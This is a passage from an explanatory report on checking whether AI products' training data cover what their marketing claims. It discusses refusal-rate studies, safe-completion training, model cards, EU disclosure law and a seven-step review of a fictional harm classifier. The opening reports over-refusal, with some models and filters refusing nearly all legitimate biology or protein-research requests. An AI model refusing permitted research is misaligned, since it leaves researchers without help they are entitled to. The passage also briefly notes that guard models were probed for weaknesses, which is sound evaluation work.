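| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.5 |

The last column shows how well a model separates the two kinds of target. Kimi refused almost everything and Mistral almost nothing, so neither separated them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused requests about human proteins more than twice as often as version 4.6, which already refused every request about the most controlled targets. But a bigger difference is not always better, because the requests about controlled targets also had a legitimate research purpose.

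These figures describe the services customers use, including any filters around the model. Of the Anthropic models' refusals, 99.8% fell under the same reason, "safety policy". Weidener and colleagues consider this consistent with a filter that uses a few standard replies. The scores therefore cannot show how much of the over-refusal came from refusal training.

Filters can also make an average misleading. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that the model's safeguards, which pass some queries to a weaker model, triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI found a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions. Both figures can be right if few sessions concern those subjects, but the second is far more relevant to a biologist.

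### Rewarding safe answers instead of refusals

Traditional refusal training teaches a model to judge the request and then either comply or decline, which works poorly for requests with both legitimate and harmful uses. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a case in which OpenAI's o3 fully answered a technical question but refused a request for the same information when the wording sounded more malicious.

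OpenAI's alternative, introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, judges the answer. The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a safe answer without operational detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, two automatic graders score each answer from 0 to 1, one for helpfulness (*h*) and one for safety (*s*), and

reward = *h* × *s*.

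A dangerous answer that gives the user everything they wanted gets a reward of 1 × 0 = 0. A bare refusal is safe but of little use, so it might get 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. General guidance without the dangerous details might get 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so training favours such answers.

To test safe-completion training, Yuan and colleagues trained one model with it and another with refusal training, keeping everything else the same. Both models answered 2,000 requests from ChatGPT users on topics related to illicit behaviour, and human reviewers compared the answers. The reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%, and the rest were ties. The safe-completion model also gave a third fewer answers that they rated clearly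 unsafe.

An automatic grader also rated the safe-completion model safer on requests with unclear intent and about equally safe on openly malicious requests overall. The model did slightly worse on malicious requests about illicit activity, though Yuan and colleagues think those extra failures were probably less severe.

The method narrows one part of the coverage gap. If the reward depends on what an answer reveals, the model should no longer give a dangerous answer to an innocently worded harmful request just because the request differs from those it learned to refuse. Other parts of the gap now depend on the graders. OpenAI assigns each training request to a safety category with its own written policy, so gaps can remain where the policies miss a harm or a grader misjudges answers in a particular language.

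Both groups of test requests came from ChatGPT, so the comparison gives no evidence about robots. If OpenAI kept this training in the later models that Sun and colleagues tested, it was not enough to make them refuse reliably when controlling a robot.

### Refusal scores that developers report

A developer's refusal score may cover only one kind of harm. OpenAI reports that, in its tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to get around its cybersecurity restrictions, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement on a difficult test, but the scores don't measure how either model handles other harms or settings.

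OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges a similar limit for its alignment tests, which are separate from its refusal tests. According to a note added in September, the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

Published refusal rates for GPT-5.6 Sol include 59% in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, 100% on Sun and colleagues' tasks in text, and 0% on the same tasks on a real robot.

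## What published records show about training data

Feng and colleagues could count the label combinations in WildGuardMix because its developers had published the dataset. Developers of most commercial models don't publish their training data, so outside reviewers must rely on the developers' descriptions of it.

### Datasheets, model cards and dataset pages

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that datasets be accompanied by a *datasheet*, a document in which the creators answer standard questions about why they made the dataset, what is in it, how they collected and labelled it, and what it is suitable for. One question is whether the dataset is a sample of some larger set and, if so, whether the sample is representative. One sentence would have been enough to answer this honestly for the 20,000 research abstracts behind Workado's detector. The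 format works less well for subtypes that the creators haven't noticed. The people who compiled CXR14, for example, had no particular reason to mention chest drains.

A *model card* does a similar job for a model. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed it in 2019, with sections for intended use, training data, evaluation data and "factors" that may change how well the model works, such as groups of people, equipment or surroundings. They accepted that some developers could not describe their training data in detail, and asked them to report at least how the data were distributed over the relevant factors, which is most of what a reviewer needs to judge coverage.

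Many models used to lack model cards. An analysis of 32,111 documentation pages on Hugging Face, cited in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), found that only 44.2% of models had one. Nearly all popular models now do. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found cards for 498 of the 500 most downloaded models on the site in January 2026.

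Chae and colleagues mostly counted safety keywords, which reveals little about training data, and a stock warning that a model "may generate harmful content" can add to the count. Developers often use one model to write or grade the training data for another, and the study's more useful finding is that model cards rarely disclose this in any standard way. The only machine-written text in the training data for Workado's detector came from ChatGPT, and a reader can't spot that kind of gap if the card doesn't name the generator. The number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how much safety documentation a model had, so popularity isn't a guide to quality either.

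*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compares ten model cards in detail with 26 sets of AI ethics guidelines. Earlier studies had praised five of the cards, and the other five belonged to models trending on Hugging Face in early 2025. All ten met a broad requirement to explain the data, training process and results. None, including the five praised cards, explained what affects the model's accuracy, although the original template has a section for it. Ten cards are too few to estimate how common this omission is among model cards in general.

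A model's name is sometimes more informative than its documentation. One of the ten models has a name ending in "finetuned-sst-2-english". SST-2 is a collection of sentences from film reviews, so anyone who recognises the abbreviation knows what the fine-tuning data covered without opening the model card.

The best records are the datasets themselves and the papers about how their developers made them. For example, Rao and colleagues' description of how they generated responses explains why WildGuardMix has no harmful refusals. Dataset download pages are less reliable. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace datasets to their origins, audited more than 1,800 text datasets in 2023 and found that, on popular hosting sites, more than 70% of licences were missing and error rates were above 50%. Licences don't describe coverage, but a page that is wrong about the licence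 may also be wrong about where the data came from.

A 2024 audit of nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets found that the number of languages and countries in public datasets had grown, but measures of how evenly the data represented them had not significantly improved since 2013. A long list of supported languages can therefore be accurate even when most of the data are in a few of them.

### What the largest developers disclose

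Developers of leading commercial models usually publish a *system card*, which describes a model and its safeguards and consists mostly of test results. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures what such documents leave out by scoring 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Twelve indicators concern how the company acquired its training data. Another five concern the data's size, languages and subject areas, whether any outsider has access to the data, and whether an outsider could recreate them.

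| Company | How it acquired the data | Properties of the data |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% | 0% |
| Writer | 58% | 40% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% |
| Google | 33% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
| Alibaba | 17% | 20% |
| DeepSeek | 17% | 20% |
| Amazon | 17% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
| Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 31% | 15% |

Without IBM, the average score for data properties would be 8%. Even that overstates what a reviewer could learn about coverage, because Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta each earned their single point for stating how much data they had used. Writer earned the same point and one more, so at most two of the 13 companies, IBM and possibly Writer, reported which languages or subject areas their data contained. AI21 Labs described its sources almost completely but did not describe the resulting mixture.

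No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its model's capability tests, although 12 published test results. Readers therefore cannot rule out that test items in the training data raised the scores.

The index's average total score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. This is weak evidence that companies became more secretive, because 55 of the indicators were new, only nine were unchanged, and Wan and colleagues deliberately made some indicators stricter. The models they assessed, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, date from the first half of 2025 or earlier. The index also gives credit for disclosures without checking them against the data, so a company in Workado's position could have earned points for a false list of sources.

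Most of the data indicators cover the training data as a whole, but refusal, for example, depends heavily on a much smaller set of examples used after pretraining. Seven companies listed the capabilities they specifically trained for at that later stage. These lists help identify the developers' aims but don't show which cases the examples covered.

### Searching open training data

When a developer publishes the whole training corpus, a reviewer can search it instead of trusting a description. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, does this for the institute's own OLMo models. It takes a reply from the model and works in three steps:

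1. It finds every stretch of the reply that occurs word for word in the training data, and extends each match as far as possible.
2. It discards matches that lie inside longer ones and keeps the most distinctive of the rest. The measure is the product of the frequencies of the tokens, *f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₙ, which is smallest for long stretches with rare words.
3. It retrieves training documents that contain these stretches and ranks them by how closely they resemble the whole exchange.

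The search takes seconds because the tool uses an index of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows each one. Looking up a phrase is like finding a word in a dictionary by opening it in the middle, then in the middle of the correct half, and so on. With four trillion positions, about 42 steps are enough.

The method requires the full training data, so it can be used on only a few models. Downloadable weights, such as those of Llama or Qwen, are not enough.

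A match between a model's reply and its training data shows that the text was present, but not that the model learned the relevant ability from it. The same sentence may occur in thousands of documents, so that removing any one of them would change nothing, or the model might have written it even without seeing it in training. The document that mattered most might also be a paraphrase or a translation that shares no long stretch of words with the reply, so a search for matching text would miss it.

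For a classifier, the search should start with the labelled data used to train it for its task. RoBERTa's pretraining data almost certainly includes advertising copy, but none labelled as written by a person or a machine.

To find out what a model learned from particular examples, researchers have to change the data and retrain the model, as Islam and Surdeanu did when they removed copyright requests from their guard's training set. A text search is better suited to simpler questions, such as whether a test item leaked or whether a refusal dataset contains any Slovenian.

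### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act contains two duties to document training data. The stricter one applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or in medical devices. Article 10 requires their training and test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. Developers must also identify gaps in the data that would prevent compliance.

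The Act's definition of intended purpose includes what the provider states in sales and promotional material, instructions and technical documents. A broad name in an advertisement could therefore expand what the training data must cover. Of the rules discussed here, this one comes closest to requiring a comparison of claimed scope with training coverage.

That duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed it from August 2026, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It left the core requirements of Article 10 in place. As of December 2026, the dates are:

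| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Public summary of training content, new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| The same summary, models already on the market before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| Data governance, high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Data governance, high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

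A high-risk system already on sale by its compliance date is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A collapsed-lung detector sold as a medical device would normally fall in the last row. A marketing company's text detector would probably not be high-risk.

Most of the resulting documents will also stay out of public view. Developers must write them for the authorities and the bodies that assess products, while customers receive instructions that include information about the training data where appropriate. Under the 2026 regulation, if a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must give that company technical documentation and known limitations, unless the provider had clearly ruled out such a use. In high-risk products, this should make it less likely that a word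 like "academic" is dropped before the description reaches the customer.

The second duty, the public summary, applies to providers of general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a "common minimal baseline" for it. According to Blankvoort and colleagues, the template has sections on general information, sources (public datasets, private data, crawled websites, user data and synthetic data) and processing. Its main aim is to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights. A developer can fill in the template properly without stating whether the refusal examples included long conversations or robot tasks.

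Compliance started slowly, and Blankvoort and colleagues found only five summaries by January 2026. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 in August. By then, most providers that used Common Crawl, a large, regularly updated copy of the web, had not stated which version they used, and none had listed the websites they crawled themselves.

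The AI Accountability Lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since reached 80 summaries, of which the lab has graded 64. For transparency, 46 of these received a C or C+, 15 did better and three did worse. No graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft or xAI scored above a C+. The best grades went to smaller developers, such as the French company Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. The grades mainly reflect the needs of rights holders, so they are only a rough guide to how useful a summary is for checking coverage.

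The lab also lists 46 models for which it found no summary but believes one is needed. Four are from IBM and two are from Writer, the companies with the highest total scores in Wan and colleagues' index. A missing summary therefore doesn't mean that a company publishes nothing about its data, and a company that documents one model well may not do so for the next. The lab cites a report by the news site Euractiv that the EU's AI Office is investigating compliance.

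California also has a training-data law. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes the first filings by OpenAI and Anthropic as broad and generalised, consistent with the law's requirement for a "high-level summary".

### The dispute over disclosure

Developers regard their datasets as commercially sensitive because competitors could copy a good mixture of data more cheaply than they could discover it. Wan and colleagues argue that the companies differ too much for shared pressures to fully explain their secrecy. One company declined to take part in their index, saying that this kind of transparency is unsuitable for firms that sell to businesses, but the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses.

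IBM's perfect score on training data shows that a company can disclose everything the index scores in that area and still sell AI. OpenAI might lose more than IBM by doing the same. IBM estimated the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, and a company that has spent far more on a leading model has more to lose.

Copyright is probably the stronger motive. A list of sources can become evidence in a lawsuit, and Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion in 2025. This is also why the public has an interest in disclosure, since authors cannot enforce their rights over books if they don't know a company used them.

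Both objections apply more strongly to publishing a list of sources than to publishing a tally. To judge coverage, a reviewer needs the number of examples for each language, genre, format and label, but usually not the titles. A tally still reveals something, such as that 8% of the data is novels, which could matter in a novelist's lawsuit, but it reveals much less than a list. A developer who won't publish even a tally could let an independent auditor inspect the data in confidence, though the public would then have to trust the auditor.

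The third reason is the risk of misuse. Anthropic and Google have cited security for withholding some of the information requested for the index. The worry is real for a guard model, because attackers could use a list of gaps in its training data to decide what to try. But secrecy gives limited protection. Feng and colleagues exposed a weakness in Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard by testing them, without seeing any of the models' training data.

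### What outsiders can infer when the data are closed

If a model reproduces a long and unusual passage word for word, the passage was very probably in its training data. Failure to reproduce a passage doesn't show that it was absent, because models reproduce only a small part of their training data. Membership inference methods look for subtler signs, such as the model assigning a text an unusually high probability. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) found that these methods barely beat guessing in most settings.

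Testing the model on separate subtypes is more practical. A low score on one subtype may reflect a gap in the training data, or that subtype may just be harder. Comparing the model with a similar one known to have trained on that subtype can help tell which, as with the students' second detector and Wikipedia text.

A reviewer who can fine-tune the model can also train it on a few examples of the failing subtype. Quick improvement suggests that the original data contained few such examples, but does not prove it, because the extra examples can also correct a bias in data that did include the subtype.

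Training dates can rule out some claims about coverage. If developers finished training a detector in early 2023, its training data included no text from Claude Fable 5.2, whatever they advertise. A reviewer who makes this argument has to know which detector model the product currently uses.

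## How to compare a claimed task with its training data

In this fictional example, a company sells a "harmful-request classifier for all languages" to customers who run chatbots or AI agents, and advertises it as 94.8% accurate. A buyer, a regulator or someone on the developer's own staff could check a real product in the same seven steps. Most of the steps are possible even when the developer keeps the training data secret.

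### Step 1: Write out the claimed scope

The reviewer starts with what a customer sees before buying: the product's name, the headline figures and the suggested uses. To interpret them, the reviewer can use the test in the FTC's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), under which the agency judges a claim by its overall impression on a reasonable member of the group it is aimed at. If reasonable customers could understand a claim in two ways and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. The reviewer should therefore write down the broadest reading that is still reasonable.

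Some readings of a label are too broad. The FTC does not hold a baker responsible for the few people who think all "Danish pastry" comes from Denmark. Likewise, no buyer would expect "all languages" to include Sumerian, but many would expect Hindi and Swahili.

The result should be a sentence that a test could show to be false. For the fictional product, it might be: "The classifier tells harmful requests from harmless ones in any language our customers are likely to use, whether the request goes to a chatbot or to an agent." *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends writing such a definition before any testing because it "bounds the scope of the claims". This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union.

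The reviewer also notes any stated exclusions. Bean and colleagues include these in their checklist for benchmarks, which they say also works on existing ones. Yu and colleagues give examples such as "English text only" or a statement that the test involved no tool use. When they applied their own checklist to AIR 2024, a safety benchmark based on government regulations and company policies, they found a comparison of its coverage with earlier benchmarks but only partial documentation of its exclusions.

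Secrecy about training data doesn't affect this step, because the claim is public.

### Step 2: Divide the scope into subtypes

The claim suggests the first divisions. The fictional company promises to cover all languages and sells to operators of both chatbots and agents, so the reviewer needs separate counts for each language and for chat and tool use. Earlier experiments suggest other divisions. For deception probes, the form of the lie mattered much more than its topic, and WildGuard needed both machine-written prompts and prompts from real users.

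Subtypes can be divided without end. *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (2024) points out that for any classifier that makes mistakes, someone can define a group on which its accuracy is zero by putting the mistakes together, but that the groups people care about in practice usually have more structure. No product could pass a review that allowed every possible grouping, so the reviewer needs a rule for when to stop. A subtype deserves its own row if people can recognise it without knowing whether the model got it right, and if a poor result on it would change what the buyer does.

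The number of combinations grows quickly even under this rule. Ten languages, 14 kinds of harm, two settings (chat and tool use) and two labels (harmful and harmless) give 10 × 14 × 2 × 2 = 560 cells. Software testers have the same problem, and they often check only that every *pair* of values occurs somewhere in the test. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) explains that this is useful because most software failures come from interactions between only a few factors. This example has 240 pairs, such as Hindi with tool use, and a well-designed set of 140 items can include all of them.

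Checking pairs of attributes is a reasonable place to stop when looking for gaps in training data. WildGuardMix, for example, was missing a pair because it had no harmful refusals. Testing each pair once is less adequate for measuring accuracy. A single failed test can expose a programming bug, but a classifier may get one Hindi request right and the next one wrong, so each important pair needs many test items. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023) notes that other researchers have criticised using such coverage measures for deep learning.

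A harder objection is that the reviewer may not know which differences affect the model's performance. Listing subtypes of collapsed lung by size or by the patient's age would not have revealed that chest drains mattered. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) treats this as normal and tests its method on groups that the developers had no information about when choosing a model.

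The best protection against missing a subtype is to add a random sample of real inputs to the planned subtypes. A sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one case of a given subtype that makes up 1% of use (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). But one or two cases may be too few to reveal a pattern, so any review can still miss problems in rare subtypes.

If the developer discloses nothing, buyers can still list the task's subtypes from their own records, which usually describe their use better than the seller could. Four subtypes are enough to show the method: English chat, chat in other languages, English tool use, and tool use in other languages.

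### Step 3: Trace the model to its developers and task data

The company that sells a product may not have trained its model, as with Workado, so the reviewer works backwards from the product to the model it currently uses, then to the people who fine-tuned that model and the labelled data they used. It helps to copy down the model's name and description at each stage, because a word like "academic" can be dropped between stages.

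If the seller discloses nothing, the reviewer can ask who fine-tuned the model, when, on which dataset, and with how many examples in each language. Sellers who won't release their data may still answer these narrow questions, and the reviewer should note any refusal in the review.

Researchers have also developed ways to identify a language model's parent from the outside. The tester in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) uses the fact that a fine-tuned model's outputs often stay close to those of the model it came from. When it reported a match, it was right 90% to 95% of the time, and it found 80% to 90% of the true relationships. A match is therefore a good lead, but the lack of one proves little. *Stemma* (2026) describes a method that needs only text answers from the suspect model, though the reviewer needs fuller access to the suspected parent. The method assumes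 that nobody has altered the suspect model to evade the test.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the order of the training data to test whether one model descends from another. Models retain text from late in training better than text from early on. If a suspect model predicts a known model's later training texts better than its earlier ones, it probably descends from that model. The researchers tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models. In all but six cases, the probability of a pattern that strong arising by chance was about one in 100 million or less.

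These methods can identify a base model but not the data someone later fine-tuned it on, which matters most for coverage. They also rely on generated text or the probabilities used to generate it, so they would probably have been of little use on Workado's detector, which did not generate text.

### Step 4: Count the items in each cell

The reviewer next counts the training and test items for each subtype. The last column of the table shows how one buyer expects to use the fictional product.

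| Subtype | Training items | Test items | Correct in test | Share of buyer's use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English chat | 90,000 | 2,000 | 1,900 (95%) | 40% |
| Other-language chat | 8,000 | 50 | 44 (88%) | 30% |
| English tool use | 2,000 | 0 | unknown | 20% |
| Other-language tool use | 0 | 0 | unknown | 10% |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,050 | 1,944 (94.8%) | 100% |

The advertised 94.8% is arithmetically correct (1,944 / 2,050). But 98% of the test items were English chat, which makes up only 40% of this buyer's use. The test could hardly have revealed a problem in other languages, because the score would have been 92.7% (1,900 / 2,050) if the classifier had got all 50 items in those languages wrong and 95.1% if it had got them all right.

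The next step is to split each row by label, because a row with a large total can still have an empty cell. If the company collected its 2,000 tool-use examples from attacks on agents, so that all of them are harmful, the training data contains no harmless tool use, and the model may learn to flag tool use itself.

The split matters for test items too. If 25 of the 50 other-language items were harmful and all six errors were missed harmful requests, the classifier would have caught only 19 of 25, or 76%. For a safety product, that is a worse result than the 88% accuracy on all 50 items suggests.

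The reviewer should also read some items in each cell, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends for test items, because a count doesn't show how varied the items are. The 8,000 "other-language" examples might be machine translations of a few hundred English requests, or 7,900 of them might be in Spanish.

If the developer won't release the data, the reviewer can ask for the table alone. Even a partial answer limits what the counts could be. For example, if the developer says only that it trained on 100,000 items and that 90% were English chat, the other three rows total at most 10,000 items. If the developer gives no answer for a subtype, the reviewer should write "unknown" rather than zero, since the training data may well have covered it.

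### Step 5: Mark the empty cells

A row can be empty in the training column, the test column or both. Tool use in other languages has no training items, so it is a coverage gap. English tool use has training items but no test items, so it is not a coverage gap, although nobody has measured how well the training worked.

*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* describes a formal way to count training gaps:

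share missing = (combinations that occur in use but not in training) / (combinations that occur in use).

The result ranges from 0, if the training data contained every combination, to 1, if it contained none. The fictional product's training data is missing one of the four combinations, so the result is 0.25. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) counts every combination equally, however common it is, but this buyer would care more that the missing one makes up 10% of use.

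The empty test cells determine how much the buyer can know about accuracy in use. The tested subtypes contribute

0.40 × 95% + 0.30 × 88% = 38.0% + 26.4% = 64.4%.

The two untested subtypes make up the remaining 30% of use. If the classifier gets all of those requests wrong, they add nothing. If it gets them all right, they add 30 percentage points:

- lowest possible accuracy: 64.4% + 0.30 × 0% = 64.4%
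- highest possible accuracy: 64.4% + 0.30 × 100% = 94.4%

Even if the classifier were perfect on tool use, this buyer would therefore get less than the advertised 94.8%, before allowing for sampling error. To reach 90% overall, the classifier would have to be right on (90 − 64.4) / 30 = 85.3% of tool-use requests. A buyer who runs only an English chatbot can ignore the other rows and expect about 95%.

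Statisticians call this approach *partial identification*, which means reporting the range that the evidence allows instead of adding assumptions to get a single number. *Weak Supervision Performance Evaluation via Partial Identification* (2023) uses it to evaluate classifiers when no correct answers are available. Assumptions can narrow the range, but the reviewer should state them. For example, the seemingly safe assumption that the classifier does at least as well as a coin toss on tool use would raise the minimum to 64.4% + 0.30 × 50% = 79.4%. That assumption would be false if the classifier flagged all tool use as harmful and most of those requests were harmless.

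These bounds depend only on the test results and the buyer's own use, so disclosing the training data would not change them. A secret test set is a bigger problem, because the buyer cannot assign the 94.8% to any row, and the figure alone sets no useful limit on accuracy in use.

A model can fail in a cell its training data covered, as the collapsed-lung detector did on patients without drains. It can also succeed in an empty cell, as when refusal training in English worked in Polish and Latvian. Someone might reasonably ask why a reviewer should count training items if only a test can show whether the model works in a given cell.

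Nobody can test 560 cells thoroughly, so the counts help a developer decide where to begin. When a test goes badly, they also help in choosing a remedy. If the classifier fails on other-language tool use, adding examples is the obvious thing to try. If it fails on a subtype with thousands of examples, the labels may be wrong, or the model may rely on a misleading clue, and more of the same data might not help.

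### Step 6: Test those cells with fresh examples

The reviewer now collects new examples for the empty cells that matter to the buyer. The examples should come from a different source than the training data, ideally from real use, and include both harmful and harmless requests. Fluent speakers should write or check those in other languages. If the training data are secret, the safest choice is text written after the model's release, because the developers cannot have trained the model on it.

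This step needs only access to the product. If the seller won't allow a trial, the bounds from step 5 are the best estimate available.

The number of examples needed depends on how precise an answer the buyer needs. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found that the error bars researchers usually report are too narrow for small tests. In one simulation with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. A model that gets every question right receives an error bar of zero, even though its true accuracy is still uncertain.

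For right-or-wrong answers, they recommend either a simple Bayesian method or the Wilson interval. If *p* is the observed share correct, *n* is the number of items and *z* = 1.96, the 95% Wilson interval is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For 44 correct out of 50, this gives (0.918 ± 0.098) / 1.077, or about 76% to 94%, so the classifier might be nearly as good in other languages as in English or make almost five times as many errors. For English chat, with 1,900 correct out of 2,000, the interval is only 94.0% to 95.9%. Using the ends of both intervals in the earlier calculation widens the range for accuracy in use from 64.4%–94.4% to roughly 60%–97%. The advertised figure is then just possible, but only if the classifier is almost perfect on tool use.

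Bowyer and colleagues also advise treating each sub-task separately, because their items don't come from a single population. The 2,000 English items therefore don't make the estimate for other languages more precise. The reviewer would need around 450 items in those languages to measure an accuracy near 88% to within about three percentage points.

### When a test finds no failures

A perfect result still leaves some uncertainty. If the true failure rate is *f*, the chance of passing *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that would still produce a perfect result 5% of the time is approximately

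*f* = 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This is known as the rule of three.

| Tests without a failure | Failure rate that remains possible |
|---|---|
| 50 | about 6% |
| 100 | about 3% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |

Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 and advises readers to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for the harm. For very small samples, an exact calculation is better. Five correct answers out of five in Hindi, for instance, are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45% (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). The software accompanying *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) does not report statistics for fewer than 15 items.

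Even well-known safety tests are too small to rule out rare failures. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 has a 73% chance of passing all 313 prompts of the StrongREJECT benchmark. A test would need about 3,000 prompts to bring that chance below 5%, and the largest of the eight tests the paper reviews has 2,100.

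These calculations assume the items are independent. Fifty rewordings of one request provide much less information than 50 different requests, since a classifier that recognises one version will probably recognise most of the others.

They also assume that the correct answers are known. Reviewers who use a language model to label the new examples add its mistakes to those of the classifier. Arawjo found that statistical tests on such labels can show differences that do not exist, even when the language model agrees closely with people. The recommended solution is to have people label a random subset and use those labels to estimate and correct the language model's bias.

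Finally, a good result applies only to requests like the ones in the test. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a summary of a February 2026 report by the US standards agency, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second estimate has a larger margin of error. Neither estimate applies to a different kind of question, so a result on English chat can't be used to estimate accuracy on tool use, even with a wider margin of error.

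Suppose that the reviewer tests 300 fresh requests in each tool-use cell. The classifier gets 270 right in English (90%) and 210 in other languages (70%). The range then becomes a single estimate:

64.4% + 0.20 × 90% + 0.10 × 70% = 89.4%.

The margin of error is roughly three percentage points either way. Almost 90% of the remaining variance comes from the 50 items of other-language chat, so further testing should start there, even though that cell was never empty.

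### Step 7: Rewrite the label to fit

With the evidence in the first table, before any fresh tests, the company could justify this description:

> This English chat harm classifier was correct on 95% of 2,000 test requests and on 44 of 50 chat requests in other languages. Its training data included tool use in English but not in other languages, and it was not tested on either.

A full version would also name the languages in the 50-item test. With the fresh results, the company could add tool use in English and its 90% score. It could also accurately list tool use in other languages with the 70% score, though a seller may prefer to omit that score and state, just as accurately, that the product is not intended for that use. Alternatively, the company could keep the old name and collect the data and test results to support it.

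When a product's name overstates what its training data covered, the name itself has to change. Under the FTC's policy, accurate information further down the page "may not remedy a false headline", because reasonable customers may read only the headline. A product called a "classifier for all languages" would mislead people even if a footnote listed every gap in its training data.

Yu and colleagues recommend calling a test result an "observed rate" and reserving "probability" for estimates that account for real conditions. They also suggest adding a safety margin when using a test result to predict performance in practice, but do not say how large it should be. A cautious buyer of the English chat classifier might plan for a 10% error rate instead of the observed 5%.

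*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) gives a good example of a limited claim. Its system translates plain-language descriptions into SysML v2, a language for engineering models, and checks the result against the language's rules. All 604 test cases eventually passed. The paper reports, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 99.51% for cases drawn from the same mixture of prompts and models, and states that this does not mean the system will succeed on arbitrary input.

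If the training data remain secret, the label can still include test results for each subtype and a statement that the developer has not disclosed what the training covered. A buyer may accept these results without the training data for a subtype with 2,000 test items, but not for one with 50.

The label should also give the model's version and the date of the tests. When the company replaces or retrains the model, the old counts and scores no longer apply, so the reviewer has to start again from step 3.
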